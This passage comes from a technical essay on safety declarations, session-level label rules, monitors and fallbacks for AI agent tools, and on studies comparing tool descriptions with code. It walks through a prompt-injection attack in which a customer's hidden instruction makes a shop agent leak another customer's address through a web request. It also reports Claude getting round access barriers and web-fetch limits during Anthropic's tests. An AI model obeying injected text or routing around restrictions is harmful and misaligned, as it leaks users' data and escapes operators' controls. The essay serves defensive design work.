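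With scoped permissions, the refund tool's developer could replace `risk_level: medium` with something like this, where the field names are again partly invented:

```yaml
effects:
  - pay: { currency: USD, max_per_call: 200, max_per_order: 200 }
  - net.egress: api.payments.example
  - reads: order_and_payment_records
```

With the limit per order, three refunds can no longer add up to 500 dollars, provided the host or the server keeps a running total. The shop can now compute its own risk level.

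### Three harmless-looking tools

The main objection to stating risk levels and permissions for each tool is that risk comes from the combination of tools, as in the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out.

Suppose the shop's agent has three tools. `read_ticket` fetches a customer's message, `look_up_order` fetches an order with the buyer's name and address, and `fetch_page` opens a web page, for example to check a courier's delivery times. None of them changes anything, so their authors could truthfully mark all three as read-only, and a host might run them without asking the user.

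An attacker now sends a message with a hidden instruction to look up another customer's order and open a page on the attacker's website, with that customer's address added to the end of the link. The agent reads the message, fetches the order and requests the page. The request itself delivers the customer's address to the attacker's server, even if the server returns a blank page. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) points out that any tool that can make a web request can carry stolen data, even if it only loads an image.

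The three capabilities required for this attack are usually found in separate tools. Zhao and colleagues ran the tools that looked risky and confirmed that 1,062 of the 12,230 had at least one of the capabilities. Of these, 1,043 had exactly one and only two had all three. A store that rejected only tools with all three would therefore have removed two and left the other 1,060.

Limiting a tool to one host doesn't always prevent attacks. Willison describes an attack on GitHub's MCP server, which could read public issues that an attacker might have written, read private code and publish proposed changes. The attack used all three abilities within GitHub, so limiting the server to that site would not have stopped it.

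The objection is right about single risk levels, but declarations are still useful. To assess a combination of tools, a host needs information about what each one contributes, which the tool's author can provide.

### A rule for the whole session

Let each tool carry a set of labels drawn from *private*, *untrusted* and *outbound*. The host keeps a running set for the session and applies this rule:

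```text
seen = {}
before each call to tool t:
    combined = seen ∪ labels(t)
    if combined = {private, untrusted, outbound}:
        refuse, or ask a person
    otherwise:
        run t
        seen = combined
```

In the attack on the shop, `read_ticket` adds *untrusted* and `look_up_order` adds *private*. Because `fetch_page` is *outbound*, the host stops before making the request. The rule applies whether or not the model recognised the attack.

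Bernstein, a program that starts and coordinates coding agents, has a working version. According to Bernstein's *Tool capability matrix and the lethal-trifecta check*, the program combines the labels before it starts an agent and again when it considers a tool call, and it refuses if all three are present. In the document's example, the tools `read_file`, `web_fetch` and `gh.issue_comment`, which posts comments on GitHub, fail the check together. A tool without a declaration receives all three labels. This default is fail-closed, but taken literally, one unlabelled tool would be enough to block an agent.

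Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is broader than the original trifecta. It allows an agent at most two of three properties in a session: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change state or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check has to supervise the agent. The rule covers the refund tool because paying a refund changes state. An attacker who uses a hidden instruction to trigger a refund steals money rather than data, so the original trifecta doesn't describe the attack. Meta also suggests that tools could declare which of the three properties they have, which would give hosts the labels they need.

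### What the rule misses

The rule depends on which tool is called, not on the contents of the call. Bernstein lists this as a limitation. Commenting on a public issue and commenting on a private one count as the same action, although only the public comment is visible to strangers. The labels also have to be correct. If the developer of `fetch_page` left out *outbound* because the tool only reads pages, the host would let the attack through.

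Some leaks need no attacker, so *untrusted* never enters the set and the rule doesn't trigger. Jiang and colleagues describe an agent that reads a salary spreadsheet, combines it with industry figures from the web, writes a summary and emails it to a distribution list. The web figures would trigger the rule, but the salaries would still leak if the agent skipped the web lookup. *ToolGuardian* describes a similar case, in which a policy allows a database tool and a GitHub tool to be used separately but denies the sequence in which database records flow into a GitHub update.

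Splitting an attack across sessions can also defeat the rule. Suppose the agent saves a customer's address in a notes file on Monday and opens the file on Tuesday with a tool that nobody labelled *private*. Tuesday's session starts with an empty set, and opening the file doesn't add *private* to it. To prevent this, the host would have to store the label with the note.

Meta warns that its version of the rule doesn't protect against an agent's errors or excessive privileges, and that it can fail if a user confirms a warning without reading it.

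### How often it would block harmless work

The plain rule would block almost everything the shop's agent does. When a customer writes in and the agent looks up her order, its reply completes the trifecta, even though she is allowed to know about her own order.

A better rule considers who will receive the data. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), private data carries a list of permitted readers, and text derived from two sources keeps only the readers common to both. If Ann and the shop may read Ann's order, and Ben and the shop may read Ben's, then only the shop may read a summary of both. The agent may send data if every recipient is a permitted reader or if no untrusted content influenced the decision to send it. *Flowsh* (2026), which describes a command shell for agents with similar controls, states the guarantee that an attacker's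 text can't cause data to reach someone who isn't a permitted reader, though the data can still reach them for other reasons. The shop's agent could answer Ann about her own order but couldn't send her Ben's address.

Even this version prevents agents from completing many tasks without human approval. Kolluri and colleagues tested simple session labels on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks, without any attacks. An agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 completed 72.3% of the tasks when a person approved every blocked call. With no approvals, it completed 43.4%, so the labels prevented two fifths of the tasks it could otherwise do. When the host asked before every consequential action, the agent completed only 35.1% unaided. These figures are only a rough guide to the trifecta rule because, once the agent has read untrusted content, the tested policy also blocks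 actions that send nothing out.

Much of the downside comes from *label creep*, in which labels accumulate and never come off, so one suspicious email in the morning restricts the agent for the rest of the day. Metere calls always joining labels "correct but blunt". *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tested FIDES, the labelling system on which Kolluri and colleagues built their own, and found that it wrongly raised an alarm in 94 of 140 scenarios where the labelled data did not affect the later action.

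Checking combinations at installation also produces false alarms. *When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) combined the capabilities of every pair among 651 skills from the store ClawHub that had passed an individual check. The scanner flagged 22.25% of the 211,575 pairs for matching a dangerous combination, such as reading files and contacting the network. After a human audit of 200 flagged matches, the researchers estimated that 18.2% of all flagged matches were real risks. The scanner found capabilities by searching for patterns in text and code, so accurate declarations might have avoided some of the false alarms.

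Operators can reduce the losses in several ways:

- **Show the model the labels.** Kolluri and colleagues' own agent completed 72.7% of the tasks without approvals. The host hides untrusted text behind placeholders, and the model knows which calls the policy would block, so it can avoid opening a message whose contents it doesn't need.
- **Start afresh between tasks.** In Jiang and colleagues' tests, resetting the labels at the end of each task cut false alarms on difficult harmless cases from 45% to 20%. This is safe only if the host also clears the old text from the model's context.
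- **Group the sensitive tools.** Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated teams of agents that pass labelled data to one another. Giving the sensitive tools to particular agents reduced the share of calls that carried a sensitive label, but no arrangement of agents prevented label creep altogether.
- **Remove labels that no longer apply.** The method in *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs actually influenced a call and drops the labels of the others. With a small open model, it removed half of the unnecessary labels, at a miss rate of 3.9% of episodes.

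## Stating prohibited outputs, mitigations and fallback behaviour

Besides its risk level, the refund tool's original safety block listed a ban on full card numbers, a 200-dollar "mitigation" and handover to a person as a fallback. None of the formats compared earlier has a dedicated field for these. An author could add them, but software can act on a rule in such a field only if it can tell from what it observes whether the agent or the tool has broken that rule.

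### Patterns, actions and meanings

An author can prohibit a pattern of characters, an action or a meaning, and each needs a different mechanism.

A full card number is usually 16 digits long, and its last digit is calculated from the others. A program can search a text for long runs of digits and check the last one, which rules out about nine in ten order numbers that merely look like card numbers. The program gives the same answer every time for the same text, but it misses a card number if the model writes the digits as words or splits them between two replies. The best place for the check is therefore the server's result, where the format is fixed and the number can be removed before the model receives it and has a chance to reveal it.

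A refund above the cap is a forbidden action, which the host or server can check for before any money moves. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes ContrAgent, a program that checks an agent's tool calls this way. In the paper's example, a rule allows refunds only after approval and only up to $42. If an agent has approval but requests $50, ContrAgent refuses the call before the refund tool runs. Checking the tool's result is too late to prevent a forbidden action, because hiding the result doesn't reverse what the tool did.

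A ban on an action also has to cover every way of performing it. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) makes this point about a rule against sending messages after reading a file, since a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure. If the shop caps `issue_refund` at 200 dollars but also gives its agent a gift-card tool, the agent can still give away more than that.

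Whether a reply contains medical advice depends on its meaning in context, which a list of forbidden words cannot capture. "Leave it on for ten minutes" is harmless in a reply about kettle descaler but may be medical advice in a reply about medicated shampoo. To detect medical advice, the host needs a *classifier*, a model trained to sort texts into categories, or a second language model that acts as a judge. Both make mistakes, so a declaration that relies on either should state its error rate.

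### What error rates mean in practice

Suppose the shop's agent writes 10,000 replies, and 10 of them (0.1%) contain medical advice. A classifier catches 95% of the prohibited replies and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

| | Blocked | Sent | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical advice | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Acceptable replies | 99.9 | 9,890.1 | 9,990 |

The classifier stops about 9.5 of the 10 bad replies but also blocks about 100 good ones, so fewer than one in ten blocked replies is bad. Raising the catch rate from 95% to 99% would stop only 0.4 more bad replies, while reducing the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would let through about 90 more good ones. A declaration that gave only the catch rate would omit the false-alarm rate, which matters most to the shop's customers.

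The 95% figure also covers only ordinary use. Someone who wants the prohibited answer can keep rephrasing the question, and if each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, they would have a better than even chance of getting the answer within 14 attempts.

Published tests of related systems show larger losses than this example. On the simulated office tasks of AgentDojo, a classifier that looks for prompt injection in tool results reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, from 47.7% to 7.95%, but it also reduced the share of harmless tasks that the agent completed from 72.6% to 41.9%. Xiao and colleagues, who took these figures from AgentDojo's published results, ran their own test of a language model as a judge on customer-service tasks from the SOPBench benchmark. The judge correctly blocked 98% of the tasks that the written procedures forbade, but completion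 of permitted tasks fell from 91% to 24%. Neither test covered a filter on the text of an agent's replies, so operators who want one still have to test it on their own conversations.

A detector can also look better in tests than it would in use, because test sets contain such a high share of unsafe cases. In another test, ContrAgent searched 571 records of agents at work, 301 of them unsafe. It found 87% of the unsafe records, and 97% of its alarms were correct. Those figures imply it wrongly flagged about 3% of the safe records. If only 0.1% of records were unsafe, as in the medical example, the same rates would produce about 300 false alarms for every 9 correct ones.

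### What a monitor can enforce

Rules about actions avoid most of these errors, but a runtime can't enforce every such rule by stopping the agent. Schneider studied monitors that watch a program one step at a time and halt it when it is about to break a rule. These monitors can base that decision on what the program has done so far, but not on what it will do later or would have done in other circumstances.

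Schneider proved that these monitors can enforce only *safety properties*, rules of the form "never do X". If Γ is the set of runs that obey the rule and σ is a run, the rule is a safety property exactly when:

σ ∉ Γ ⇒ there is a step *i* such that, for every continuation *τ*, σ[..*i*]*τ* ∉ Γ

Here σ[..*i*] means the first *i* steps of the run. In words, every run that breaks the rule has a step after which nothing can undo the violation. "Never refund more than 200 dollars" qualifies because a refund of 201 dollars breaks it permanently, and the monitor can halt the agent just before that refund.

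A monitor that can only halt the agent can't enforce a rule such as "Always notify the customer after a refund". The agent could always send the notice later, so the monitor can never conclude that the agent has broken the rule, and halting the agent would guarantee that it never sends the notice. In a similar example from commerce, Schneider notes that a monitor can prevent a seller who has been paid from doing anything except deliver, but it can't make the seller deliver.

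Adding a deadline does not solve the problem. "Notify the customer within 60 seconds" is a safety property, since the rule is permanently broken if the minute passes without a notification. However, the monitor cannot enforce the deadline by halting the agent, because time keeps passing. Schneider points out that a limit counted in steps can be enforced, because a halted program takes no more steps. This would not help the shop, as the agent would stop within the limit but the customer would still not be notified.

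Monitors also cannot enforce rules about the flow of information, for a different reason. Whether a message reveals a secret depends partly on what the message would have been if the secret had been different, and a monitor observes only one run. According to Schneider, monitors said to prevent such leaks enforce a stricter rule. The session labels discussed earlier do this by stopping any message that might leak a secret, whether or not it does, so they block a lot of harmless work.

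A monitor that can change the agent's actions can enforce more rules than one that can only stop them. It could hold a refund until the agent has written the notice, then release both together. It could also send a standard notice itself whenever a refund goes through. It can still enforce rules only on actions it controls, so it can send an email but can't make the customer read it. Schneider notes that telling the agent a step was refused and letting it continue doesn't widen the range of enforceable rules.

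The author can often avoid the problem by requiring the duty before the action. "Pay no refund until the notice is in the outgoing queue" is a safety property, and an ordinary check before the call can enforce it. The notice would have to describe the refund as requested rather than completed, because the payment could still fail.

ContrAgent accepts rules that require a follow-up action, but it can't guarantee that the agent will take it. If a rule requires a confirmation after each refund, the program treats the rule as pending until the agent sends one. At the end of the session, it reminds the agent of anything still pending and records a failure if the agent does nothing. An employee who reads the record could then send the confirmation.

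### Mitigations as claims

The original block listed `max_refund_usd: 200` under "mitigations". A reader can't tell whether a check exists, where it runs or whether anyone has tried to bypass it. To be useful, the entry needs a test that could prove it false, the version that was tested and a person or team responsible for it.

For the refund cap, a tester could request exactly 200 dollars, then one cent more, and then several small refunds on the same order. A few well-chosen cases can test the cap well because the server compares numbers the same way each time. A mitigation that depends on a model, such as "the agent ignores instructions in customers' messages", needs many more trials. An agent that passes 20 independent trials could still have a true failure rate as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

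Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, proposes a written contract for an agent's behaviour that sets a target of 100% compliance with its safety rules across repeated trials. The template does not specify the number of trials, and 100% compliance over a few trials is weaker evidence of safety than the same result over many.

Results also depend on the choice of test cases. When Xiao and colleagues wrote ContrAgent's rules for AgentDojo without knowledge of the attacks, 11.1% of the attacks on GPT-4o succeeded. When they derived the rules from recordings of the same attacks, 0.79% succeeded. They describe the second result as a diagnostic rather than a fair test, but a vendor could truthfully use it to advertise "blocks 99% of attacks".

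A test result applies only to the version that was tested, and much of what changes an agent's behaviour is outside its owner's control. Song's examples are a provider retiring a model version, another department revising a policy and a data source changing format. An average score can hide the effect of such changes. In Song's illustration, a new release raises overall accuracy from 86% to 91% but fails 4% more often on a rule about legal compliance. The release would pass on a composite score, but an operator would not approve it.

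Song therefore gives every rule a permanent number and does not reuse it after the rule is retired. Test files refer to the number, and an automatic check confirms that each rule has at least one scenario and one automated test. A named business owner approves the intended behaviour, and an engineering lead maintains the tests. A tool's declaration could use the same arrangement on a smaller scale, with the tool's developer responsible for checks in the server and the shop for checks in its host.

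### Choosing a fallback

When software blocks a call or a call fails, the system can refuse, retry, undo what it has done, continue with fewer functions, or hand over to a person. The right choice depends on the reason:

| Fallback | Example for the refund tool | When it fits | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refuse | Pay nothing and return an error | The rules forbid the request | The model looks for another route |
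| Retry | Repeat the request after a timeout | The fault is temporary | The customer is paid twice |
| Undo | Remove the refund from the evening queue | Someone finds a mistake before the money leaves | The money has already left |
| Degrade | Look up orders but pay no refunds | The payment provider is offline | The customer thinks the refund is on its way |
| Hand over | Pass the conversation to an employee | The case needs judgement | Nobody is available |

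A single line such as `fallback: hand_over_to_person` is too coarse. It would refer every brief network fault to an employee, and it gives no instruction for night shifts, when there may be no employee available. Some servers proceed when they can't ask the user.

Missing information is easy to overlook. Suppose the refund server queries the order database for how much the shop has already refunded, and the database doesn't respond. If the developer's code treats an empty reply as zero, the server pays another 200 dollars. Song distinguishes between lookups that succeed but find nothing, lookups that fail and lookups that return outdated data. If a required item is missing, the agent must name it and either withhold the action or pass the case to a person. It may not fill in a default. Song separates both responses from asking the user to clarify an ambiguous request, because otherwise the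 operator can't tell whether the problem was the evidence, the risk or the question.

### Why an instruction is a weak fallback

A developer could write the fallback into the tool's description: "If a refund is refused, stop and call an employee." But the model that has to follow this instruction still has an unfinished task after the refusal, and it usually has other tools it could try instead of stopping.

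Reports from real use suggest that models don't always stop when restricted. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by its model Claude, two of which involved getting round a restriction. Claude worked around barriers to reach data that required a token or a fee, and it used link-shortening services to avoid limits in its web-fetching tool. Anthropic considers the real-world impact of the cases it found minimal, but these two kinds still matter for fallbacks because the restricted agent took another route. Anthropic removed that route by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

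In the SOPBench tests, external enforcement prevented forbidden tasks more reliably than written instructions did. With the written procedures in its prompt, an agent running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly avoided 94% of the forbidden tasks, but only 45% when it ran on a smaller version of the model. ContrAgent, which checked the agent's calls from outside, achieved 98% with both models. Long instructions also made the agent too cautious. It completed 87% of permitted tasks when there were few rules, but only 18% when there were ten or more.

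A stronger fallback ends the task so that the model can't take another step. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one that Anthropic built for its own tests of models. When a classifier detects an aggressive attempt to escape the test environment, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier can still miss an attempt, but when it detects one, these steps don't depend on the model's cooperation.

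Recovery can also run outside the agent. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) simulated robots supervised by a separate software layer that can interrupt an action, roll it back or give control to a person. In 1,000 random trials, the layer intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions. When conditions changed during a task, unsafe continuation fell from 100% to 22.2%. The remaining failures show the limit of any fallback, which can start only once the problem is detected. The layer's detection rate during execution was 61.3%, compared with zero for methods that only check actions beforehand.

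Many refusals are easy to fix, so the task shouldn't end at every one. ContrAgent returns a short message with the rule the agent broke and, where possible, the step that has to come first, such as checking the refund policy. In SOPBench's healthcare tasks, the agent still completed fewer of the permitted tasks with ContrAgent (83%) than without it (90%), because it sometimes gave up when it could have tried again. A sensible declaration would let the agent correct a wrong order number but end its turn if the request was refused because of the amount.

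### Policy Cards and behaviour contracts

Several researchers have proposed formats that include prohibitions, safeguards and fallbacks. An operator would fill these in for a whole agent, whereas a tool's author writes a declaration for one tool and doesn't know which other tools the agent has. The operator can take facts about the tool from its declaration.

*Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes the Policy Card, a structured file of rules for one agent in one setting. Each rule names an actor, an action, an object and a condition, and its effect is `allow`, `deny` or `require_escalation`. In the example for a bank's payment agent, a payment of up to 2,000 goes through if the customer's identity is confirmed, the risk score is low and the payee is familiar. A high risk score sends the payment to a supervisor, and a match on a sanctions list stops it. The card also names an owner and a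 version, lists the data to log and sets targets, such as handling 95% of escalations on time. Some events, including a transfer without an identity check, count as automatic failures.

Even precise rules can leave gaps or conflict. A payment of 2,500 to a familiar payee that passes every check matches none of the three payment rules that Mavračić prints. An otherwise low-risk payment from an unexpected location matches both the rule that allows it and the rule that requires a supervisor. A runtime needs a default for the first case and an order of precedence for the second, and two runtimes with different defaults or orders of precedence would treat the same card differently.

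The card for a medical triage assistant denies an action called `issue_diagnosis`, in an attempt to prohibit a kind of content by prohibiting an action. This works if the assistant can give a diagnosis only through that action. If it wrote "this is probably shingles" in the free text of a permitted recommendation, the rule would not apply, and the operator would need a classifier to detect the diagnosis.

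Song's contract is easier for a business owner to read. It lists what the agent must and must not do, and when it should ask for clarification, withhold an answer or escalate. Tool names and test scripts are in separate files that refer to the contract, so engineers can change them without altering the rules.

| | Policy Card | Song's contract | ContrAgent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited outputs | `deny` rules and automatic failures | Numbered rules in plain language | Logical rules about calls, results and text |
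| Mitigations | Detectors with thresholds and required evidence | Separate files linked to each rule | The compiled rules are the safeguard |
| Fallback | Escalation and a plan for withdrawing changes | Clarify, withhold or escalate | Block, redirect or escalate |
| Evidence | Worked examples that pass a format checker | Two case studies, neither a controlled experiment | Tests on four benchmarks |

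*Agent Contracts* (2026) sets limits on time and resources, but halting a model mid-response would need support from the company that runs it. Bhardwaj's Agent Behavioral Contracts, as summarised in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), separates hard rules from soft ones, includes recovery steps and treats compliance as probabilistic. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes policies that the agent's owner signs, with signed receipts for the decisions made under them. Its framework, also called AgentBound, is unrelated to the system by Bühler and colleagues.

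Policy Cards have the least supporting evidence. Mavračić's checker confirms that a card is complete and internally consistent, which is useful before deployment, but it doesn't measure whether an agent obeys the card. Mavračić expects separate software to enforce the rules, and also describes agents that read their own cards and check themselves. For those agents, a card would constrain behaviour little more than a tool's description does.

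ContrAgent has the best results. On SOPBench, it raised the share of forbidden tasks correctly blocked from 32% to 98%, while completion of permitted tasks fell only from 91% to 90%. It added 0.135 seconds to a typical task. The benchmark suits the method because it states its procedures explicitly and the researchers built ContrAgent's rules from them. Two of the three researchers also work at Sponsio Labs, and ContrAgent is based on that company's software.

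Its failures reflect the difference between checking actions and checking meaning. Of the AgentDojo attacks it missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call, for instance because the attacker only wanted the agent to write something in its reply. In the other 18%, the agent made a harmful call with values that were legitimate in themselves.

A count of broken rules can also mislead. On a third benchmark, of customer-service conversations, an older Claude model completed between 25% and 60% of the tasks in all four of its attempts, depending on the domain. It completed no task in all four attempts without breaking a rule. But in 97–99% of its successful conversations, it broke a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn, which is much less serious than issuing an unauthorised refund. An operator should therefore rank its rules by the harm they prevent before using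 the total to judge an agent.

### A refund block that can be tested

The developer of `issue_refund` could now replace the original safety block. The new one omits the risk level because the shop can compute it from the tool's effects. The field names are invented, as before.

```yaml
name: issue_refund
version: 2.3.0
safety:
  owner: refunds-team@vendor.example
  prohibited_outputs:
    - id: P1
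      pattern: full_card_number
      where: tool_result
      enforced_by: server
      action: mask_all_but_last_4
    - id: P2
      deny_if: already_refunded_usd + amount_usd > 200
      counted_per: order
      enforced_by: server
  mitigations:
    - claim: P2 also holds for simultaneous calls
      test: tests/order_cap
      passed_on_version: 2.3.0
  fallback:
    over_cap: [refuse, end_agent_turn, hand_over]
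    refund_history_unavailable: [refuse, hand_over]
    payment_timeout: retry_once_with_same_request_id
    no_employee_available: keep_pending
```

The claim about simultaneous calls is included because a running total can fail when two requests arrive together. Each request might read a total of zero before the other is recorded, and both would then be paid.

| Entry | Test | Result needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
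| `version` | Compare the installed files with release 2.3.0 | They are identical |
| `owner` | Report an invented fault | Someone responsible replies |
| P1 | Refund orders paid with test cards | Only the last four digits appear |
| P2 | Refund 200 dollars, then one cent more on the same order | The server refuses the cent |
| Mitigation | Send two refunds of 150 dollars at the same moment | The server pays only one |
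| `over_cap` | Ask for 500 dollars | The agent makes no further calls, and an employee receives the conversation |
| `refund_history_unavailable` | Disconnect the order database | The server pays nothing, and an employee receives the conversation |
| `payment_timeout` | Let the provider pay but discard its reply | The customer receives one refund |
| `no_employee_available` | Close the staff queue | The request stays pending |

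The vendor can test the card numbers, the cap and the timeout without the shop, because the server handles them. Ending the agent's turn and reaching an employee depend on the host, so the shop has to test those itself, and again whenever it changes its chat software.

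## How far declarations match what tools do

Tests like these show whether one vendor's declaration is true. To find out how accurate declarations are in general, researchers have compared thousands of them with the code and instructions they describe.

### The gap as two sets

Let *D* be the set of things a tool declares and *A* the set of things it can do. (In the earlier comparison of hints, ceilings and grants, *A* covered everything the agent could do.) Under-declaration is *A* \ *D*, the things the tool can do but doesn't declare, and over-declaration is *D* \ *A*.

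Suppose the developer of `issue_refund` declares that the tool pays refunds, reads order records, contacts the payment provider and writes a log file. The tool stopped writing the log last year. A colleague also added a line that sends each refund's amount and the customer's email address to an analytics service.

```text
D = { pay, read orders, contact payment provider, write log }
A = { pay, read orders, contact payment provider, contact analytics service }

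A \ D = { contact analytics service }
D \ A = { write log }
```

The undeclared transfer is the more serious error, because the shop doesn't know that its customers' addresses are being sent elsewhere. The outdated log entry matters mainly if a host uses the declaration as the limit on what the tool may access. The tool would then keep access to a folder it no longer needs, and an attacker who took over the tool could use that access.

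A coarse vocabulary makes declarations look more accurate than a fine one does. If the developer could declare only "network" and not individual hosts, that entry would also cover the analytics service, and *A* \ *D* would be empty.

It is also hard to establish what belongs in *A*. A researcher who reads the code will include branches that never run in practice, while one who runs the tool will miss anything the test didn't trigger. If the analytics line applied only to refunds above 150 dollars, a test with a 40-dollar kettle would miss it.

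### How often authors declare anything

Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, randomly sampled 400 servers from the official MCP registry. All were servers that users install through npm, a JavaScript package manager, and run on their own machines. He tried to start each one once, without repairing it or supplying credentials. The 195 that started offered 2,766 tools, of which 58.8% had no annotations. Of these servers, 72 annotated every tool, 122 annotated none, and one had no tools. Developers therefore seem to make one decision about annotations for each server, perhaps because they copy a template.

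Annotations were much rarer in a sample from GitHub. For *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) searched the site for MCP servers, ranked the results by stars and screened them by hand until they had 100 projects. Of the 1,856 tools in these projects, 325 (17.5%) had annotations.

Afsar's random draw gave obscure servers the same chance as famous ones, but it covered only local npm servers that start without credentials. The GitHub sample contains popular projects and excludes any that generate their tool definitions while running. Popularity alone can't explain the lower figure, because Afsar found that only 41.5% of tools lacked annotations in a small hand-picked set of reference and popular servers. A few large servers can also swing the result when servers annotate all their tools or none. The largest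 in the random draw had 300 tools, 11% of the total. The GitHub sample may also be some months older, since its authors searched for known vulnerabilities in February 2026 and Afsar drew his servers in August.

The highest figure comes from a survey of remote servers. In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) requested the tool lists of all the remote servers in the registry in July 2026 and received 98,291 tools from 4,838 servers. Of these tools, 74.0% had at least one of the four hints. But a single publisher had supplied 45.0% of the tools, each with all four hints, and without that publisher the share fell to 52.8%.

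Tool authors may also fill in a field without thinking about it. `destructiveHint` appeared on 65.8% of the tools, but most of these were also marked read-only, which makes the hint meaningless. The hint applied to only 12.9% of all tools, and 3.1% were marked destructive.

Plain-language descriptions are far more common than annotations, but they rarely deal with safety. Every tool in the GitHub sample had a description. About two thirds of the descriptions gave only the tool's basic function, and 7.0% mentioned a security restriction or warned against misuse.

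### Errors in prose descriptions

Another group, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, built a program called DCIChecker to compare MCP tools' descriptions with their code. They define a tool as inconsistent if:

Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act or Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim

Here Φ is the set of functions the tool performs, and Ψ is the set of its effects on its surroundings, such as changing a file or sending data out. The part about effects covers only under-declaration, so a tool is inconsistent if it has an effect it doesn't disclose, but not if it discloses an effect that never happens.

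For each tool, DCIChecker collects the function that runs when an agent calls it, the helper functions it uses up to three levels down, and sensitive operations such as network requests. It sends this code and the tool's description to a language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, in two separate prompts, one asking whether they are consistent and the other whether they are inconsistent. If both answers agree, including on the type of any inconsistency, DCIChecker accepts the verdict. Otherwise, it gives the model both explanations and asks for a final decision.

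The opposed prompts are needed because a model's answer tends to follow the framing of the question. On 400 real tools that people had labelled, the direct prompt alone found only 47% of the inconsistent ones. The reverse prompt alone found all of them, but about a fifth of its flags were wrong. The full procedure found 97.5%, with 96.0% of its flags correct and an overall accuracy of 96.75%. It needed arbitration for 38% of the tools.

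DCIChecker would probably find a smaller share of inconsistencies in ordinary use than it did in the test. The researchers tested 200 tools that it had flagged and 200 that it had passed, although it passes about eight times as many as it flags. Of the 200 it had passed, 5 were inconsistent. At that rate, it would have missed about 380 inconsistent tools in the full collection while correctly flagging about 1,830, or about 83% of the total. This estimate is rough because it depends on only five errors.

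The full collection had 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python. DCIChecker flagged 1,907 tools (9.93%), and 35% of the servers had at least one flagged tool. The share of flagged tools rises to 11.2% when tools without a usable description to compare with the code are excluded. Sixty percent of the flagged tools came from 8% of the servers.

Most of these errors would waste an agent's time rather than endanger anyone. Three quarters concerned the tool's function, and the most common type was a description that included something the code couldn't do. One tool was described as providing local weather forecasts but looked up exchange rates. Undisclosed side effects made up 24.8% of the cases, or about 2.8% of the tools that could be compared. For example, a tool described as converting "local" PDF files uploaded them to an outside service.

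A false claim about a safeguard can be worse than no claim. One tool for placing orders on an exchange was described as requiring the user to approve each order, but its code submitted orders immediately. A host's developer who believed the description might have left out their own confirmation step.

DCIChecker examines code without running it, so it can miss behaviour that depends on settings or on code more than three levels down. It also found only 26 of the 40 vague descriptions that Shi and colleagues planted in a separate test. The same model answers all three prompts, so arbitration can't correct a mistake that the model makes both times.

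### Errors in annotations

There is much less evidence about wrong annotations. Trofimov and Novikov recorded what servers declared but never called a tool, so their survey can't show whether the annotations were true.

The best available figure is a by-product of Yao, Yang and colleagues' research on confirmation prompts, *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026). They used language models to read the source code of a sample of tools from the registry, identified 269 as destructive, and paired each with 41 hosts and development kits. In 5.4% of the pairs, after weighting, the tool's author had marked it as read-only or non-destructive and its server didn't ask anyone for confirmation. The share rose to at least 10.6% when they added destructive tools that their search program had overlooked. The error rate among annotated tools must be higher than these figures, since many destructive tools have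 no annotations.

However, some of these annotations may be correct. The researchers counted a tool as destructive if it could send messages or move money, but an author can truthfully set MCP's `destructiveHint` to false for such a tool. The models' labels were also somewhat too strict. Two people checked a sample and disagreed with the labels for 5 of the 56 tools they were sure of, each time judging the action reversible or harmless.

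### Errors in skill metadata

In *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills*, Wu, Li and Liu (2026) applied the set definition to skills. Their system, BIV, takes *D* from a skill's metadata (including its prose description and any structured fields) and *A* from its code and instructions. Both sets use the same list of 29 capabilities, such as reading a sensitive file, making a web request or overriding the agent's instructions.

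For each set, BIV uses ordinary programs to parse the files and a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, to read the prose. The model has to quote a passage to support each capability it reports. BIV discards any capability whose quoted passage isn't in the skill, which removes 5.7% of those the model reports. In Python code, BIV can also follow data from one function to another, for example from a stored password through an encoding step to a web request. In JavaScript and shell scripts, it only looks for patterns within a single file, so it misses data that passes between files.

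The researchers ran BIV on 49,943 skills from the OpenClaw registry and found 250,706 mismatches. The share of skills with at least one mismatch was 80.0%, or 91.0% if the count includes mismatches that didn't fit into any group of similar cases.

BIV's 80.0% is far above DCIChecker's 9.93%, mainly because BIV applies a stricter standard. If a skill's description says that it summarises a company's sales, and its script reads a setting from the computer's environment, a reviewer would hardly call the description misleading. BIV still records a mismatch unless the metadata mentions access to the environment. BIV covers 29 kinds of capability, and few authors would mention every one that their skill uses. The figure is good evidence that a store can't use this metadata as an inventory of what skills do, but it doesn't mean that four in five skills deceive their users.

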